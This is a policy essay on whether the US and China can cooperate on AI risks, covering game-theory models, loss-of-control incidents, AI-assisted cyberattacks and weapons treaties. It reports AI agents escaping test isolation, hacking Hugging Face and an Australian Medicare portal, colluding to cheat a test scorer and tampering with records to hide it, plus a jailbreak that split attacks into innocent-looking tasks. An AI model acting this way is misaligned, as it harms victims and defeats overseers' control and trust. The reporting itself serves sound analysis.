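American officials have their own reason to be suspicious, because American companies run the systems that a limit would affect first. Suppose the two governments banned any model more capable than the best American one. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could keep improving until they caught up. Freezing everybody's progress would instead favour the United States by preserving its lead. It is hard to design a limit that both sides would consider fair.

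People who want the two governments to discuss loss of control disagree about how much to attempt. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the Americans to use the September dialogue to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a modest exchange of technical practices without negotiation. The exchange would cover reliability failures but not export controls or policy on open-source models.

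### A game of restraint

A simple example from game theory shows why two governments can both fear an accident and still fail to prevent it. The United States and China each choose either to restrain their most advanced AI work or to press on. If one state presses on alone, it gains 10 from its lead and the other loses 10. If both press on, neither gets ahead, so these gains and losses cancel out. If at least one state presses on, an accident happens with probability *p*, and each state loses 1,000 if it does.

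The American result comes first in each box below.

| | China restrains | China presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 0, 0 | −10 − 1,000*p*, 10 − 1,000*p* |
| **United States presses on** | 10 − 1,000*p*, −10 − 1,000*p* | −1,000*p*, −1,000*p* |

If China presses on, the United States faces the risk of an accident whatever it does. If it restrains itself, it expects to lose 1,000*p* from the accident and another 10 from falling behind. If it presses on too, it expects to lose only 1,000*p*. Pressing on is better by 10, however large *p* is. The same is true for China, so each country's best reply to a rival that presses on is to press on too.

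If China restrains, the United States gets 0 by restraining too and 10 − 1,000*p* by pressing on, so restraint is better only when *p* exceeds 1%. Above that figure, mutual restraint is stable because neither state gains by breaking it. Both pressing on is also stable, so the two governments could still do that if they did not trust each other. Below 1%, each state does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had restrained.

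Trust matters even when *p* is above 1%. A state that is unsure what its rival will do should restrain itself only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than 0.01 divided by *p*. That threshold is one in five if the risk of an accident is 5%, and one in two if the risk is 2%. The higher a government thinks the risk is, the less it needs to trust its rival before restraining itself.

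The bigger difficulty is that the two governments may believe different things about *p*. Suppose one believes it is 5% and the other 0.2%. They expect these results for themselves:

| What happens | State that believes 5% | State that believes 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| It presses on alone | −40 | 8 |
| Its rival presses on alone | −60 | −12 |
| Both press on | −50 | −2 |

The worried state prefers restraint if the other state also restrains itself. The less worried state prefers to press on in either case, since it gets 8 instead of 0 if the other restrains itself and −2 instead of −12 if the other presses on. The worried state can predict this, so it presses on too, and expects to lose 50 instead of 60. Both states would have preferred mutual restraint to this outcome, and both might sincerely sign a statement supporting it. But if nobody could check compliance, only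 the worried state would have a reason to keep its word.

The worried state could offer the other state compensation. It values mutual restraint at 50, while the other state gives up 8 by restraining, so both could gain from a deal. In practice, China would probably ask for access to advanced chips, which Washington regards as a means of continuing AI development.

It is also unclear which government is more worried about loss of control. In Geneva, the United States seemed to be. But by September 2026, Xi was calling for measures against loss of control while Trump was calling concern about AI a "hoax", so an American negotiator could no longer assume that Beijing was the side that needed persuading.

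People in the industry are familiar with this logic. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September that holding up his own company's training would achieve nothing, because other companies' models would develop anyway. He felt he had no choice but to join the arms race, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu worried more about his job and who would own the best AI than about an accident, but his reasoning is the same as that of a state in the right-hand column of the first table.

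The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes that the risk is the same whether one country presses on or both do. Suppose instead that the probability of an accident is 2% if one country presses on and 4% if both do. A state whose rival presses on would then lose 30 by restraining itself and 40 by pressing on too, so restraint would be its best reply. The risk could rise this way if the second country doubled the number of dangerous experiments, or if competition led both to take fewer precautions.

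The example also has only one round, while real governments deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a broken promise. Companies make many of the decisions, and they compete with rivals at home and abroad. Restraint comes in degrees, and a careful developer can continue with a lower *p* than a careless one. The figures of 10 and 1,000 are invented, and no one knows the real ones. The size of *p* would be the most useful thing to learn, which is why both governments paid attention when AI agents began to break into other people's computers.

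### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended to keep them off the internet and mostly apart from one another, but both barriers failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the operation of its products.

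Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that an independent review found about 700 agents had joined the attack, far more than the one or two that early accounts had suggested. METR and Redwood Research, two American organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, carried out the review. The 700 were among about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

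The agents' motives were narrow. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents most often joined the attack to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They interfered with records of their own actions to hide the cheating, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

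OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed training its most advanced systems. It called the incident a "warning shot" and admitted that one of its teams had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, more than a month before the attack.

METR and Redwood took no payment for their independent review, which covered only the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They did not assess how far the agents had penetrated the two companies' systems or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. Outsiders therefore depend largely on OpenAI for information about the consequences and the repairs, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that it is back in control.

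### The Australian Medicare portal

A smaller incident, then unknown outside OpenAI, had happened a few weeks earlier. An internal OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. On 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public material. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found the incident in a later review of billions of agent runs and told the Australian government on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach.

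The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", while his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The incident may still have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia's government set up a taskforce, and the case has strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

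### What the incidents show

Both incidents show that AI agents can exceed their authority without anyone telling them to, and can behave harmfully even when their assignment is harmless. The Medicare agent was looking up statistics, a task thousands of companies want agents to do. After 2026, it is hard to dismiss this form of loss of control as science fiction.

Neither incident shows that people can't stop such systems. OpenAI ended the tests when it understood what was happening. It says its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they got into Hugging Face. It also found that its public product's safeguards could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI was describing its own safeguards, but it is plausible that they would help, since it had run these agents under unusually loose conditions.

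The delay in noticing is more worrying. The agents regained unauthorised internet access on 8 July, and the security alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July. Even a system that is easy to switch off can do a lot of damage in eleven days. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, but a more capable group of agents would probably leave fewer traces.

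In the game, these accidents would count as losses far smaller than 1,000. They show that small failures of control are fairly common when developers test advanced agents carelessly, but they don't establish how often a small failure might grow into a catastrophe. Someone who already put the risk at 5% can cite the eleven days, and someone who put it at 0.2% can cite the fact that OpenAI regained control and has since improved its monitoring.

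Chinese systems have misbehaved too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of an isolated test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. Thorbecke cites US-based Frontier Security as saying that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole during a cybersecurity test. She also mentions a DeepSeek paper, co-written by its chief executive, that describes agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". Cases like these weaken Eric Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers may be too far behind to encounter the problem.

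### How people in China responded

The first Chinese reaction to the Hugging Face break-in was largely patriotic. Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because leading American models refused to analyse the attack. Experts interviewed by the Global Times took this as proof that openness and cooperation work better than technological barriers (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*). State-run accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model.

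The Chinese model probably played a smaller part than these reports implied. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* quotes a Hugging Face manager who said the model helped the company contain the attack quickly. But the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read both investigations closely and found no evidence that open models had provided much defence during the attack. Hugging Face seems to have used GLM-5.2 mainly to work out afterwards what had happened.

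Chinese specialists soon turned to practical measures. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under China's industry ministry, advised organisations to treat every agent as a potential insider threat and restrict what it can do. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, was most struck by the agents' persistence. He wrote that a human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, while an agent can fail ten thousand times and still succeed. He wanted firm limits on agents' running time, computing power and network access, and stricter disclosure of incidents.

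The science ministry's newspaper covered the findings in late August in neutral, technical language and proposed no policy. ChinaTalk concluded that Beijing understood the threat but did not yet feel much urgency. That judgement now looks slightly too cautious. Within three weeks, the internet regulator described AI's "self-accelerating trend" in its new safety framework and asked whether AI could develop too fast for humans to control. Like Wang Lihong, who warned about escaped agents, the regulator treated runaway AI as a real problem, even while the foreign ministry was dismissing the American debate.

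Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, saw the incident as an argument for cooperation. But in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest place to start and puts malfunctions of advanced systems second. For malfunctions, she suggests comparing test methods, reporting incidents, classifying risks and setting up a joint technical group that meets regularly. She doesn't propose limiting what either country may develop, even though she is among the Chinese scholars most sympathetic to working with Washington.

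### Applying the five tests

Small failures of control and systems that nobody can stop do well on different tests.

| Test | Small control failures | Systems that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments think the harm serious | **Mostly passes.** Both have seen real cases, and Beijing has written guidelines for agents. | **Unclear.** Officials in both countries mention it, but neither government has given up much to prevent it. |
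| The harm falls on both and is not a weapon | **Partly.** An escaped agent could hit either country, but a government could disguise an attack as an accident. | **Passes.** Nobody can aim such a system. |
| The sides can discuss it without handing over capability | **Mostly passes**, if they share warnings and consequences but not techniques. | **Partly.** Serious discussion soon reaches how the best systems work. |
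| Each side can check the other's promises | **Partly.** Victims may notice a break-in, but failures inside a laboratory can stay secret. | **Fails so far** for limits on training. |
| The remedy costs both about the same | **Mostly passes.** Developers on both sides need agents that respect their permissions. | **Fails.** A freeze favours the leader and a common ceiling favours the follower. |

Small failures do worse on the second test than the extreme scenario because it may be hard to tell whether they were deliberate. Xiao warns that a government could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, especially when it has little time to decide. It could also mistake a deliberate attack for a malfunction. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, Washington could say that the agent had acted on its own, and Beijing would have no easy way to tell whether this was true. Incidents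 like the one at Hugging Face make the excuse more believable. A warning from one government to the other would be useful in such a case, but the government receiving it would still have to decide whether to believe it.

The record on the third test is encouraging. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their findings on the break-in, with Chinese translations. A Chinese official could learn, without any diplomatic exchange, how many agents took part, what they were trying to do and how OpenAI responded. Companies may be less open about an incident that exposes valuable research, but the summer's reports suggest that much of what a foreign government needs to know is safe to share.

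The two forms of loss of control differ most in cost. China's guidelines of May 2026 require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and leave the final decision to the user. Since July, OpenAI has expected its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. These measures are similar although nobody negotiated them, and each developer has commercial reasons to want them, because few customers will buy an agent that breaks into government websites. The two governments could plausibly build on these measures to create matching domestic safeguards.

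A limit on the most advanced systems would require a much stronger belief in the danger, probably shared by both governments. Kyle Chan of Brookings, as summarised by ChinaTalk, thinks China will take meaningful action only once it sees AI safety as a domestic priority, as happened with climate policy. Smog in Chinese cities did much to cause that earlier change. A Chinese AI agent that damaged a Chinese bank or hospital would probably persuade Beijing more than another American warning.

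## Can cyber misuse support an agreement?

The United States and China are among each other's chief adversaries online, so they share only part of the danger from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Both would like to stop a gang that uses AI to shut down hospitals, but neither is likely to promise to stop spying on the other. An agreement would therefore have to focus on criminals and last while the two governments kept hacking each other.

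### States, criminals and the people in between

Government hackers mostly steal secrets, and some prepare for war. American officials say that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon has hidden in the networks of American power, water and transport companies so that China could disrupt those services in a crisis. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. Neither government has much reason to give up such operations just because AI makes them easier.

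The two governments' interests are closest on criminal misuse. Criminals mostly want money, and when a gang locks a company's files and demands a ransom, the victim's country loses and the other country usually gains nothing.

Some hackers belong to neither group. In 2020 American prosecutors charged five Chinese men over intrusions at more than 100 companies. Some of the men had allegedly robbed video-game companies for profit, and one had boasted that his ties to the Ministry of State Security would protect him. Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a private company in Shanghai, described its hacking for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. A government can tolerate such hackers because they are useful, then call them criminals when another government complains.

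AI makes it harder to tell these attackers apart, because they can all use the same tools. ARTEX is a free program that lets a language model plan a break-in and carry it out. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, its users have included two groups linked to China, several extortion gangs and someone who attacked South Korean financial institutions. The security company CrowdStrike thinks this last attacker was probably an individual in China. A victim who finds traces of ARTEX therefore learns very little about who the attacker was. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

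### The 2015 agreement

The two countries have tried to limit hacking before. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to respond to each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity, to set up a hotline for problems with those requests, and to hold ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year.

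The promise about theft depended on the thief's purpose. It ruled out stealing the design of a jet engine to help a manufacturer, but not stealing the same design to learn how to defeat the aircraft. It also did not cover the best-known breach that year, in which hackers took the records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

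That December, China's state news agency reported that criminals had carried out the breach. Few people in Washington believed this, since American officials had already blamed Chinese intelligence. The episode is a bad sign for an agreement about non-state actors, because such an agreement gives each government a reason to describe its own spies as criminals.

Studies disagree about what happened after the agreement. The security company FireEye examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. It reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions had fallen by about 90% in two years, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, publicity about Chinese hacking, and American pressure. That pressure included criminal charges against five Chinese officers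 in 2014 and a threat of sanctions shortly before the summit. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the announcement.

Both companies could count only the intrusions they noticed, so a fall in their figures could mean that Chinese hackers were stealing less or hiding better.

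By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement, although he accepted that attacks had fallen dramatically at first. Americans still argue about whether the agreement was worth having, though the two sides' claims could both be true. Defenders say that a narrow promise backed by a threat of sanctions reduced theft for two or three years, while critics say that Beijing moved the work from army units to more skilful hackers at the Ministry of State Security and its contractors.

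Commercial theft did not provide a lasting basis for agreement, since the restraint promised in 2015 had largely ended by the time the trade war began in 2018. It was a poor candidate from the start, because Washington cared far more about it than Beijing did and almost all the burden of stopping fell on China. Criminal attacks harm the two countries more equally, so the failure of the 2015 promise is only a partial guide to how an agreement about criminals would do.

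### What AI can now do for an attacker

In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of what it called the first reported espionage campaign run largely by AI. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told the model that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences.

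Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. The AI sometimes gave false results, such as passwords that did not work or public information presented as a secret discovery. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had not released the technical evidence needed to check its account.

Later cases have made the general picture easier to believe. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that an espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX on 17 October 2026 and targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers got into only nine of them. A person chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at important moments, while the agents tried one attack route after another. In August,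 Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since handing routine work to AI.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to measure the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

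Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten when AISI tested it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

These networks are easier to attack than a well-run bank's because they have no defenders watching, the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, and it starts with network access that a real attacker must first obtain. With only ten attempts, luck may explain part of the difference between three successes and six. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against strong defences, but it concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself. Many hospitals and local governments are also weakly defended.

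Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests. If they are right about GPT-5.5, Mythos was less unusual than it seemed, but governments should worry more because two companies reached the same level within weeks of each other.

Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that any AI-based attack seen today originates with Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. That is wrong, since Anthropic's own account concerned an American model. In June 2026, investigators found 13 servers in Hong Kong from which Chinese hackers had used both Claude Code and DeepSeek against governments and financial companies, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026).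 Attackers use whichever models work, so safeguards in only one country achieve little.

### How a protocol on non-state actors would work

Companies' existing practices suggest what Bessent's unpublished protocol of May 2026 could contain. If a gang wanted to use a powerful model to rob a bank, a protocol could hinder the gang at five points.

The gang might first try to steal the model's *weights* (its trained parameters) and run a copy without its maker's safeguards. A protocol would require developers to protect their weights to an agreed standard. The American research organisation RAND has a five-level scale for such security. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that assessors put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three, which means they can withstand conventional attacks but not the best state spies.

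Level three may be enough to keep out most gangs. But a company won't want to explain its defences to Beijing, because hackers linked to China are among the most likely thieves. Each government would probably have to enforce the standard at home and share few details with the other about how it does so.

A gang that can't steal a model can try to get access as a customer. Developers can check who customers are and what they want the model for, and limit the most capable versions to customers they know. A gang using a stolen identity may still pass these checks. MacCarthy and Schonander describe an American example from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with blocks on sensitive cybersecurity questions, while the US government restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

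Next, the gang asks the model for help, and the model should refuse. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and often add a *classifier*, a separate program that reads the conversation and can block it. The 2025 campaign exposed a weakness in these safeguards. Each request looked innocent on its own, so developers also have to look for suspicious patterns across many requests. Strict refusals also block defenders, who ask many of the same questions, as Hugging Face found when American models refused its requests in July. A developer that knows its customers can refuse strangers more often while still helping the defenders it knows.

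If the developer closes the gang's account, the gang will probably move to another company, perhaps in the other country, unless someone warns that company. In September American officials floated a proposal for American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. The proposal was part of a wider idea of cooperating to monitor AI-directed attacks, which Washington reportedly planned to raise at that month's summit (Stan, 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*). A useful warning could describe the gang's methods without naming other customers. But an American company often can't tell whether a hacker in China is a criminal or a contractor for a ministry, and a warning to Beijing could tip off the contractor, so Washington would probably withhold warnings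 in doubtful cases.

Finally, the gang needs a flaw in the bank's software. The two countries run many of the same programs, so a fix made in one can protect both. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Mythos to help its members find flaws and strengthen their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander say it had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. No Chinese institution belongs to it, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. A Chinese bank still benefits when the maker of a shared program issues a fix, but it gets no such benefit for flaws in software that only China uses.

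Governments will share fixes for software flaws much more readily than the flaws themselves. An unrepaired flaw can be used to break into other people's computers, so the NSA keeps some secret. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence has access to these reports. But each country has a reason to want the other's factories and banks to be well defended. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite two scholars' warning that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing could affect the world as the COVID pandemic did.

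Nothing in this list requires either government to accept the other's political ideas, but US statements could well lead Chinese officials to see the protocol as a set of American rules. Bessent told CNBC in May that Washington would put "US best practices, US values" into the arrangements and "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

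### The weakest link

Another example from game theory shows why the benefit of each country's safeguards depends on the other's. Suppose adopting safeguards lowers each country's payoff by 2, and criminals who use AI lower it by 20. The loss from crime falls to 4 only if both countries adopt safeguards, because attackers otherwise use the less protected model.

If both adopt them, each country loses 2 in costs and 4 in harm, or 6 altogether. A country that adopts them alone loses 22, because it bears the same costs and still suffers the full harm of 20. The American result comes first in each box.

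| | China adopts safeguards | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **United States adopts safeguards** | −6, −6 | −22, −20 |
| **United States does not** | −20, −22 | −20, −20 |

Two outcomes are stable. If both countries have adopted safeguards, neither wants to drop them, since it would save 2 but suffer 16 more in harm. If neither has adopted them, neither wants to start, since it would lose 2 and gain nothing. Each country is better off by 14 in the first case, but they can easily remain in the second.

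This is a much easier problem than restraint on the most advanced AI, because neither country gains by cheating. A country that adopts safeguards risks wasting 2 for a chance to gain 14, so it should adopt them if it thinks the other has more than a one in eight chance of doing the same.

The example assumes that one country's safeguards are useless unless the other country has them too, which is too pessimistic when one country's models are better. Suppose a single country's safeguards cut the harm from 20 to 15, because criminals have to use a weaker model. A country acting alone would then lose 17 instead of 20, and each would adopt safeguards whatever the other did. This is closer to the situation of American companies, which have restricted their best models without waiting for China.

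An agreement is harder to reach when safeguards cost one country more than the other. If they cost China 18 instead of 2, it would lose 22 by joining and only 20 by staying out, so it would refuse. In this example, China would join only if safeguards cost it less than 16. That cost depends mostly on what the protocol requires of developers who give their models away. A developer in a third country could also undermine the agreement by publishing an equally capable model without safeguards.

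### Open-weight models

Most of the protocol assumes that people use a model through a company. A criminal can use an open-weight model without going through a company that could check his identity or see his requests.

China's leading models are nearly all open, and they are not far behind American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with earlier American models. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

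The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. It occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around that by asking again a few times.

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would soon match Mythos. The evidence since then is mixed. British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3, released in August, was only about four months behind.

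The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complicated attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Defenders probably have a few months after a new ability appears in a closed model before it appears in a free one, but many organisations take longer than that to fix their software.

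Before release, a developer can test what the model does once someone has removed the safeguards, delay publication while others repair their software, or keep the most capable version on its own servers. It can also try not to teach the model to hack. In October 2026 Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping the model's general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews.com. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Removing the data should help, but a model that writes good code already has much of what a hacker needs, and someone with enough data and computing power could teach it the rest.

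Developers can do very little about misuse after they release a model. ARTEX's author withdrew the program's code in October because people were misusing it, but copies continue to circulate, including a paid edition. A model's weights would be just as hard to recall. The largest models need a lot of expensive hardware, so many users will rent computers to run them. The rental companies could screen these customers, though a well-funded gang could avoid the screening.

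China has good reasons to keep its AI models open. MacCarthy and Schonander explain that openness lets Chinese companies embed their models widely in other people's technology, at home and abroad. Developers like models that are cheap and easy to adapt. Openness probably also helps because China is short of advanced chips, and users of open models supply their own computing power. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that if Washington used the talks to press China to close its models, Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry.

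Washington would also be asking China to give up open models while wanting more of them at home. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan encourages open models, and Bessent told Congress in September that America needs more of them to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

But Beijing would consider some limits on openness. In October it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, and restrictions on exporting AI tools that look for software flaws. The draft cites the danger that such tools could be used against critical infrastructure and core government systems. If Chinese regulators counted a general model that hacks well as one of these tools, China would be limiting open release for its own reasons, and an American negotiator would have much less to ask for.

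### Where cyber misuse passes the tests

Criminal attacks do much better on the five tests than attacks by governments and the groups they tolerate.

| Test | Attacks by criminals | Attacks by states and groups they tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments think the harm serious | **Passes.** Mythos alarmed both capitals, and China has drafted controls on AI hacking tools. | **Passes**, but mostly because each fears the other. |
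| The harm falls on both and is not a weapon | **Mostly passes.** Gangs attack both countries, though some also work for a government. | **Fails.** |
| The sides can discuss it without handing over capability | **Partly.** Repairs and criminals' methods are fairly safe to share. Unrepaired flaws are not. | **Fails.** A serious discussion would reveal each side's methods and targets. |
| Each side can check the other's promises | **Partly.** Anyone can test an open model, but outsiders can't see how a company screens its customers. | **Mostly fails.** Investigators can sometimes identify the attacker, but a government can deny it. |
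| The remedy costs both about the same | **Partly.** Safeguards on hosted models cost both sides little. Limits on open release cost China more. | **Unlikely.** In 2015 the burden fell mainly on China. |

The result on the fourth test is better than it might seem, because open models are easier to inspect, even though they are harder to control. British and American testers learned how Chinese open models behave by running them, without needing Beijing's permission to enter a laboratory. Chinese testers can't do the same with Mythos 5, so on this point Beijing would have to take more on trust than Washington.

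The failures in the right-hand column limit what an agreement could cover. The two governments could not honestly sign one that condemned all AI-assisted hacking, and the next operation like Volt Typhoon would give either side grounds to withdraw. An agreement on ransom attacks on hospitals and theft from banks would have a better chance, especially if it left out espionage. It could support warnings and matching safeguards on hosted models.

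Delaying the release of open models would be easier to agree on than banning them. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks for extra safety testing without any treaty. The two governments could ask every developer of a model that is good at hacking to do the same for a month or two, and to report any flaws it finds to the makers of the vulnerable software. Chinese companies could still give their models away, and banks in both countries would have extra time to repair their systems.

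## Can biological and chemical misuse support an agreement?

If terrorists started an epidemic in the United States or China, it would probably reach the other country, so each has a direct interest in the other's safety from biological weapons. That interest could support a joint statement and similar rules for companies in both countries. But it is a poor basis for inspections, because each government suspects the other of breaking the treaty that bans these weapons.

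### Why it looks like the easiest shared risk

Both governments employ hackers, but both have renounced biological weapons. Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and China says it has never had one. A promise to keep such weapons from terrorists would therefore not require either government to give up a capability that it admits to wanting. The weapons are also of doubtful use to a state because they are slow and unpredictable, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, points out in *Trump-Xi Summit*.

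In 2004 the United States and China both voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which legally requires every country to take measures against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors. The resolution does not mention AI, but an American negotiator who wanted Beijing to stop Chinese models from helping terrorists could present the request as a way to carry out this existing obligation.

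Chemical weapons are a smaller shared danger than biological weapons because their effects stay where the attack happens. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The cult had money and trained scientists, and had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. A gas attack in Chicago would not make anyone in Beijing ill, but a chatbot that helped the attackers could also help others in Beijing, so each government still has a reason to care about the safeguards on the other's models.

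### One treaty with inspectors and one without

Both countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its members declare certain chemicals and the plants that make or use them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the plants. The inspectors also watched members destroy their declared stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, though none has done so.

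The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025). *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) compares it to a gentleman's agreement. Members are supposed to report yearly on their laboratories and other relevant activities, but nobody checks the reports. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

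Inspections are harder in biology because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. An inspector who finds a working vaccine plant learns little about what its owners intend. Negotiators still spent years working on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Fluegel reports that some specialists now think real verification may be impossible.

An AI agreement could build on the chemical treaty's common list of dangerous chemicals and on its organisation, where American and Chinese experts already meet. For biology, the two countries would have to agree on a list first.

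### How much AI helps a beginner

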